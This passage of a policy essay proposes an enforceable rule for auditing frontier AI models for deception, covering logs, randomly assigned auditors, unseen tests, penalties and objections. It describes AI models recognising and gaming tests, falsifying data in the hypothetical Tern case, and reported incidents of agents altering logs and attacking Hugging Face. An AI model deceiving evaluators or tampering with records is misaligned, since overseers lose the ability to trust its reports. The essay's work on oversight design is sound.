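Without such an expert's findings, a court would struggle to judge how good the company's tests were. Suppose the attorney general sues Harrow for announcing that Tern "does not deceive its users". Harrow's records show no deception in 3,000 test runs. The judge can confirm that the runs took place, but would need technical evidence on whether Tern recognised them as tests. If no auditor examined this at the time and Harrow has since deleted the model, that evidence may no longer exist.

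A lawsuit also covers only conduct that someone has discovered. The court can examine the 80 or more incidents that OpenAI counted, but it has no sample it could use to estimate how many OpenAI missed. If the documents show no further incidents, there may have been none, or the monitoring may have failed.

If the state wins, somebody will have to check that OpenAI obeys the court's order. An order to keep complete logs and read urgent alerts within an hour would be easier to enforce than one to monitor agents "adequately", which would lead to another dispute over what is adequate. The court could also require an outside assessor, but this doesn't always work. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to obtain outside assessments of its privacy controls every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that the controls were effective, although Facebook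 had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data.

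## What the cases show about designing an enforceable rule

Facebook hired the firm that assessed its privacy controls, and AI developers choose their own auditors under most of the arrangements below.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Publication and reporting | Who can impose what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | None | Public report after OpenAI's redactions | Nobody |
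| Gujarat's experimental pollution audits | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Site visits to take readings | Readings go to the regulator | The regulator can cut off utilities or close a plant |
| UK and US testing institutes | The government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | None | UK papers and summaries; the US administration halted CAISI's assessments in June 2026 | Neither institute can impose anything |
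| Illinois act (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Summary and redacted report | Attorney general: fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | None | Developer's own framework and risk summaries | Attorney general: fines up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), assessment by a licensed verifier | Developer | Developer | Unredacted materials and staff | Full report to the government | Attorneys general: fines up to $1 million per violation per day; Commerce Secretary: suspension |
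| ASSURE Act (bill) | State of California | Unspecified | Unspecified | Incident reports to the state | Emergency office: orders to contain an incident or disclose information |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer; the Commission for its own evaluations | Normally whoever appoints | "Adequate" for the developer's evaluators; everything employees can reach for the Commission's | Developer's report to the AI Office | Commission: fines up to 3% of turnover, restriction or recall |

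Under every AI arrangement in the table, outsiders rely on records that the developer keeps. None of the arrangements sets a minimum standard for a deception test, and none requires a second party to repeat a random share of the auditor's work, as engineers did in Gujarat.

Voluntary commitments have similar gaps. In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. But as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence means. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter requirements. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

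The arrangements differ most in whether the people who see the evidence can act on it. California says its attorney general has seen far less of OpenAI's evidence than the August investigators did, but only the attorney general can take the company to court. The European Commission comes closest to both access and authority, although it has not yet penalized an AI developer under the AI Act.

### A sample rule

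The following rule combines the parts that seem to have worked. It would apply to developers above a size threshold, and a regulator would set the technical details.

1. *Testing.* Before a developer first uses a new frontier model internally, and again before release, it must test that version for deception. The tests must have at least a 95% chance of revealing deception that occurs in one run in 1,000. The developer must report how often the model appeared to recognise the tests.
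2. *Records.* From the start of training, the developer must log every test, including abandoned ones, and everything the model does in internal use. Neither staff nor models may be able to change the log. The developer must send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the log each day and keep the log for five years.
3. *Unseen tests.* The regulator must assign an auditor at random from a qualified pool. The auditor runs tests that the developer has not seen, with access to the log, the model's internals and its raw chains of thought. The developer pays the regulator a fixed fee, supplies the computing, and may not train on these tests.
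4. *Back-checks.* A public institute must repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests.
5. *Correction.* The auditor must report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. A failure is an inadequate test, an incomplete log, or a deception rate above the regulator's ceiling for that use. The developer must restrict the affected use within 72 hours and correct the failure within 30 days. The auditor must confirm the correction with new tests.
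6. *Sanctions.* The regulator may fine a developer daily for late or incomplete records. For skipping a test or missing a deadline, it may fine the developer up to 3% of its revenue or research spending over the last four quarters, whichever is higher. It may suspend a model if the developer fails to correct it or misleads the auditor. A developer that promptly reports its model's deception pays no fine for the deception itself.

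### Why the rule has these parts

An auditor can verify the testing duty by counting runs and checking which version the developer tested, without judging the model's motives. If the runs are independent, about 3,000 are enough to meet the standard. Harrow, the invented developer, ran 1,000 on its model Tern. Those runs would have had only a 63% chance of revealing deception that occurs at a rate of one in 1,000.

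The rule sets no limit on how often a model may appear to recognise a test. A limit would reward developers for training models not to mention that they might be in a test, and auditors would then lose one of their few signs that a clean result is weak evidence.

OpenAI has already accepted something like this duty in principle. It has asked Congress to require alignment tests before deployment, monitoring for misalignment, and prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

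The fingerprint in the second clause is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone later alters the file, it will no longer match the code, but nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. With daily fingerprints, the August investigators could have checked whether agents had altered OpenAI's message board after each day's code was filed. A fingerprint cannot reveal an entry that was false when made, so the logging system has to run where models cannot access it. A fingerprint also cannot reveal a test that Harrow never logged. An auditor could look for unlogged tests by comparing the log with records of computing use, but might still miss a small one.

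Unseen tests address what Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and reduce their emissions during it. Researchers found the higher emissions by testing the cars on ordinary roads. Tern might also recognise an unseen test as a test, but Harrow could not have trained it on that particular one.

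The auditor can also learn from comparing its results with the developer's. Suppose Tern falsifies data once in 3,000 runs of Harrow's own tests and 24 times in 3,000 runs of the auditor's. The gap is too large to be luck, but the auditor's tests might be harder, so the auditor should also run both sets on other developers' models. If only Tern shows the gap, Harrow has probably trained it to pass the familiar tests.

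The regulator assigns the auditor because conflict-of-interest rules alone miss too many conflicts. The more than 100 signatories of an open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) ask that evaluators have full editorial control and that their pay not depend on their findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's detailed independence standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard cannot stop developers from using future access to influence current evaluators. Random assignment would largely remove a developer's power over future access but would not address job offers, so the regulator would also need to bar auditors from joining a developer for perhaps a year after auditing it.

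The pool of evaluators needs an administrator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This body could run the pool for the regulator, provided developers had no say in its assignments.

Back-checks make repeated cheating by auditors risky. If an auditor invented the results of one test, checking a random fifth of the tests would have a 20% chance of exposing it. An auditor who faked ten tests would escape detection only about 11% of the time. The institute should discipline auditors for reporting the wrong version or a false number of runs, rather than for reporting a different deception rate, because honest auditors can get different rates by chance.

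The correction clause must specify which deception rate counts. Tern falsified data four times in 1,000 runs, all in the 500 runs in which it did not mention being tested. The upper 95% limit on the rate is about 1% for all the runs and about 2% for those 500. The regulator should use the higher limit, because a model's behaviour when it shows no suspicion is probably a better guide to ordinary use. The regulator could also set a lower ceiling on the rate for a model that manages other models than for one that drafts emails.

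Thirty days is a short deadline for retraining a model, but developers replace their models every few months, so Tern might be off the market before a longer deadline required Harrow to fix it. The auditor needs new tests to confirm the correction because Harrow could otherwise train Tern to behave well only in the situations where the auditor had found the problem.

The auditor must also be free to tell the regulator everything. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law, argues that confidentiality agreements should never keep an assessor's findings from regulators. It also argues that legislators should require assessments first and leave the criteria to rulemaking, as the sample rule does, because waiting for an authoritative standard could postpone assessments indefinitely.

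### Prescribing methods or results

A law could prescribe a method, such as 3,000 runs of a named scenario, or a result, such as a deception rate below 0.1% in ordinary use. Courts can enforce a prescribed method fairly easily, because they can check whether Harrow ran the scenario 3,000 times. But Harrow could train Tern on the scenario, or keep running it long after every model had learned to recognise it. Legislators would also struggle to keep the list of scenarios current. The UK institute expected its hardest cyber range to last for some time, but models beat it at the first attempt.

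Supporters of the FRONTIER Act therefore prefer laws that prescribe results. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The non-profit Fathom, which promotes such licensing, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances, and that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unsound.

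A result rule depends on accurate measurement, and nobody can yet measure how often a model deceives when it does not classify the situation as a test. Harrow could comply without reducing deception by using a test that Tern can identify as a test, defining deception narrowly or ending a test early after favourable results. Verifiers might also compete to find less deception, and the threat of losing a licence deters them only if somebody else discovers what they missed.

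The sample rule sets requirements that an auditor can check, such as the statistical strength of the tests, the records and the deadlines. It leaves the test scenarios to the regulator and the auditors, who can change them without new legislation. The ceiling on deception is a standard for results, but a model that stays below it is not declared honest.

Harrow could also game this mixture. It could meet the required number of runs with 3,000 nearly identical copies of one easy scenario. A good auditor would reject these copies because they are not independent, but the regulator would have to define how much the scenarios must vary. Harrow could also split one model into several products, each just below the size or risk that triggers a stricter ceiling. The regulator could prevent this by counting together all products built on the same underlying model.

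### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker analysed deterrence in 1968 by treating a penalty as an expected cost. If a violation brings a gain *G*, and the company faces a fine *F* with probability *p*, the fine deters a company that cares only about money when *pF* ≥ *G*. Here *p* is the probability that the violation is found, the regulator acts on it, and the regulator wins. If an auditor has a 50% chance of finding a violation, and the regulator acts on half of those findings and wins 80% of its cases, then *p* is 20% and the fine must be at least five times the gain.

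Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The highest fine in Illinois for a single violation is $3 million, which a company with that revenue takes in about every 23 minutes. The table compares penalties for such a company, assuming it could gain $100 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it | Probability needed to deter a $100 million gain |
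|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | Above 100%, so impossible |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | Above 100%, so impossible |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 2 days | 27% |
| 30-day suspension of a model that brings in a tenth of revenue | $554 million | 3 days | 18% |
| 3% of yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate | $2.04 billion | 11 days | 5% |

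The Illinois fines could still be large in total if a court counted many violations, and bad publicity may cost a developer more than any of the fines. The suspension figure is lost revenue, which slightly overstates the cost because the developer would spend less on computing.

A maximum penalty set as a share of turnover keeps pace with a company's size only if the law uses recent figures. The EU uses the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate, 3% of annual revenue is $168 million, less than a tenth of the figure in the table. A 3% revenue rule would also set a maximum of only $300,000 for a developer that spends $2 billion on research and has $10 million in revenue. The sample rule therefore uses figures from the last four quarters and replaces revenue with research spending when that is higher, which would raise this developer's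 maximum to $60 million.

Unlike a fine, a suspension protects the public by stopping the model from doing harm, but it is a weaker deterrent than it looks. Suppose Harrow skips a test that would have delayed Tern by 20 days, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out. A 20-day suspension would only cancel Harrow's gain if the regulator catches it, and Harrow has an 80% chance of keeping that gain. A suspension would have to last 100 days to deter Harrow by itself. Suspending Tern only until Harrow completes the test, and adding a fine, would be fairer to customers.

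Raising *p* is often easier than raising *F*. If a daily fingerprint fails to arrive, the regulator knows at once, so a fine slightly above what Harrow saves by not sending it is enough. A shelved test is much harder to discover, so it needs a far larger penalty. The sanctions therefore increase with how easily a developer could hide the violation as well as with how much harm it could do.

The fine for concealing deception must also be large enough that hiding it costs more, on average, than reporting it. Harrow would pay no fine for reporting that Tern had falsified data, but it would have to restrict Tern's use. If the restriction cost $50 million and Harrow thought it had a 10% chance of being caught hiding the result, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make reporting cheaper.

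Personal penalties may deter executives even when a fine would barely affect their company. Under the FRONTIER Act, violating an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk. For a very large company, the prison term is a much stronger deterrent than the fine. A law should reserve prison for people who knowingly defy an order or falsify records, because researchers who fear prosecution for an honest mistake might avoid testing for deception.

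### Insurance, procurement and liability

Insurers could penalize poor testing without waiting for a regulator to prove a violation. An insurer might charge Harrow more, or refuse to cover it, if its logs were incomplete. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments promptly decide insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, so that companies know what their insurance covers. They also suggest that governments buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks.

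This would work better for moderate harms than for catastrophes, because insurers have little reason to charge for damage above a policy's limit. The law should also forbid companies from insuring against the fines, because such insurance would remove part of the deterrent.

Governments could refuse to buy any model that lacks a current audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest particularly strict conditions for uses such as health and defence. An agency can apply such a condition at its next purchase without proving a violation in court, and private customers might copy it. But the condition has little effect on a developer that does not want government contracts. Unless it covered the whole company, it also would not apply to an unreleased research model like the one that ran most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could misuse the condition to punish a company for political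 reasons, so it should depend on a published audit result.

Auditors also need to fear some consequences. In 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, suggested that a healthy market for independent evaluation might depend partly on liability, perhaps including auditors' own. But even careful auditors miss most skilled deception in blind exercises. If they had to pay whenever a model they had passed caused harm, they would either leave the market or object to every model.

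The law could instead make auditors liable for failing to do the work they had promised. An auditor who reported 3,000 runs and carried out 300 would owe damages, while one who carried out all 3,000 and saw nothing would not. A cap of perhaps ten times the fee, or $10 million on a $1 million fee, would keep ordinary mistakes insurable. The cap should not apply to deliberate falsification. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation. For a specialised evaluator with few other sources of income, losing accreditation might be worse than paying damages.

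### Would the rule change what developers do?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, which has named eight conditions for effective outside assessment, is sceptical that testing alone achieves much. Miranda Bogen, director of its AI Governance Lab, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Bogen listed measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a requirement to fix deficiencies, and clearly assigned responsibilities.

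The sample rule handles correction well because it sets a deadline and a penalty. It also divides responsibilities fairly clearly: the developer tests, the auditor checks, the institute repeats the tests and the regulator decides. The rule is weaker on communication because it requires only that the regulator and the developer be told about a failure. A company attacked by a model, as Hugging Face was by OpenAI's agents, needs to know sooner than a regulator might tell it. Legislators should add a duty to warn anyone a failure has put at risk.

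The largest gap is the lack of measurement standards. The rule specifies how statistically strong a test must be, but there is no agreement on what makes a good deception scenario. A public institute would have to develop and revise the scenarios, and until it did, a developer could fairly complain that its ceiling was partly arbitrary.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen and colleagues worry that industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and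 may miss harms to civil rights. A deception rule is also narrow, because a model can discriminate against job applicants without deceiving anyone. The rule should therefore leave other laws in place, and passing a deception audit should not protect a developer from a lawsuit over a different harm.

### Objections

Ajeya Cotra, one of the August investigators, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is "putting the cart before the horse". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Trade groups have made a similar point for longer. The technology association TechNet called mandatory outside audits premature in comments that the NTIA cited in its 2024 report.

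If the science is immature, legislators should avoid requiring auditors to certify that a model is safe. The sample rule does not require this. Most of it concerns facts that auditors can already establish, such as whether a test took place and whether the log is complete. The rule would also produce evidence that researchers need, especially if auditors published each test after retiring it. Its ceiling on deception is harder to defend, but a regulator could start with a high ceiling and lower it as researchers learned how test results relate to behaviour in ordinary use.

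A passed audit could create false confidence and make a company more willing to give a model dangerous responsibilities. A certificate that states the limits of the tests would help, and it should expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. Some readers will still see only the word "passed", so the regulator should penalise a developer that advertises a certificate as proof that its model is honest.

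The rule would also increase the pressure on developers to train models to pass the tests. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Unseen tests reduce this problem, but a developer could still train on similar ones. The law cannot sensibly ban all such training, because training a model to be honest would look much the same. But it could require developers to keep at least one method of detection, such as a probe that reads internal activity, out of training. If the model's scores improved on the tests but the probe still indicated deception, the auditor would have reason to doubt the improvement.

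BSA (2024), a software trade group, argues that internal assessments protect trade secrets and that some outside assessors may lack adequate security. The security concern is serious, since a thief who stole a frontier model from an auditor could do more harm than the audit prevented. Auditors should therefore work on the developer's premises or through a secured connection, without taking copies of the model. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse an audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they pay to attack their systems.

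BSA also argues that internal assessments cost less, which matters to small companies. Interface, a European think tank, replies that outside assessments cost very little compared with what the largest developers spend on training. Each is right about the companies it has in mind. At the price of the UK institute's cyber runs, 3,000 runs of each of ten scenarios would cost about $5 million, or $20 million a year for a developer with four major models. A company with Anthropic's revenue takes in that much in under three hours. For a developer that spends $100 million a year on research, $20 million would be a fifth of the research budget, and the rule could become the kind of "regulatory moat" that the Center for Democracy and Technology warns about. The regulator could let smaller developers run fewer scenarios or shorter tasks, unless their models were as capable as the leading developers'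 models.

Countries will not adopt identical rules, so a developer might face several audits of the same model. Governments could avoid most of the duplication by accepting one set of logs and test results while keeping their own ceilings and penalties. Illinois's provision for equivalent federal laws is a small example.

The rule would be harder to apply to developers in countries that refuse to cooperate. Rubio-Licht notes that Chinese companies may be difficult to involve. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, but public weights don't give access to the training records. A government could require a developer to provide those records before selling the model in its market, but it could not stop people from downloading the weights. It also could not easily prevent a developer from moving its riskiest internal research to a country with no such rule. The regulator could require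 any developer that sells in its market to log and report internal use worldwide, but it would need the cooperation of the country where the computers are to check those reports.
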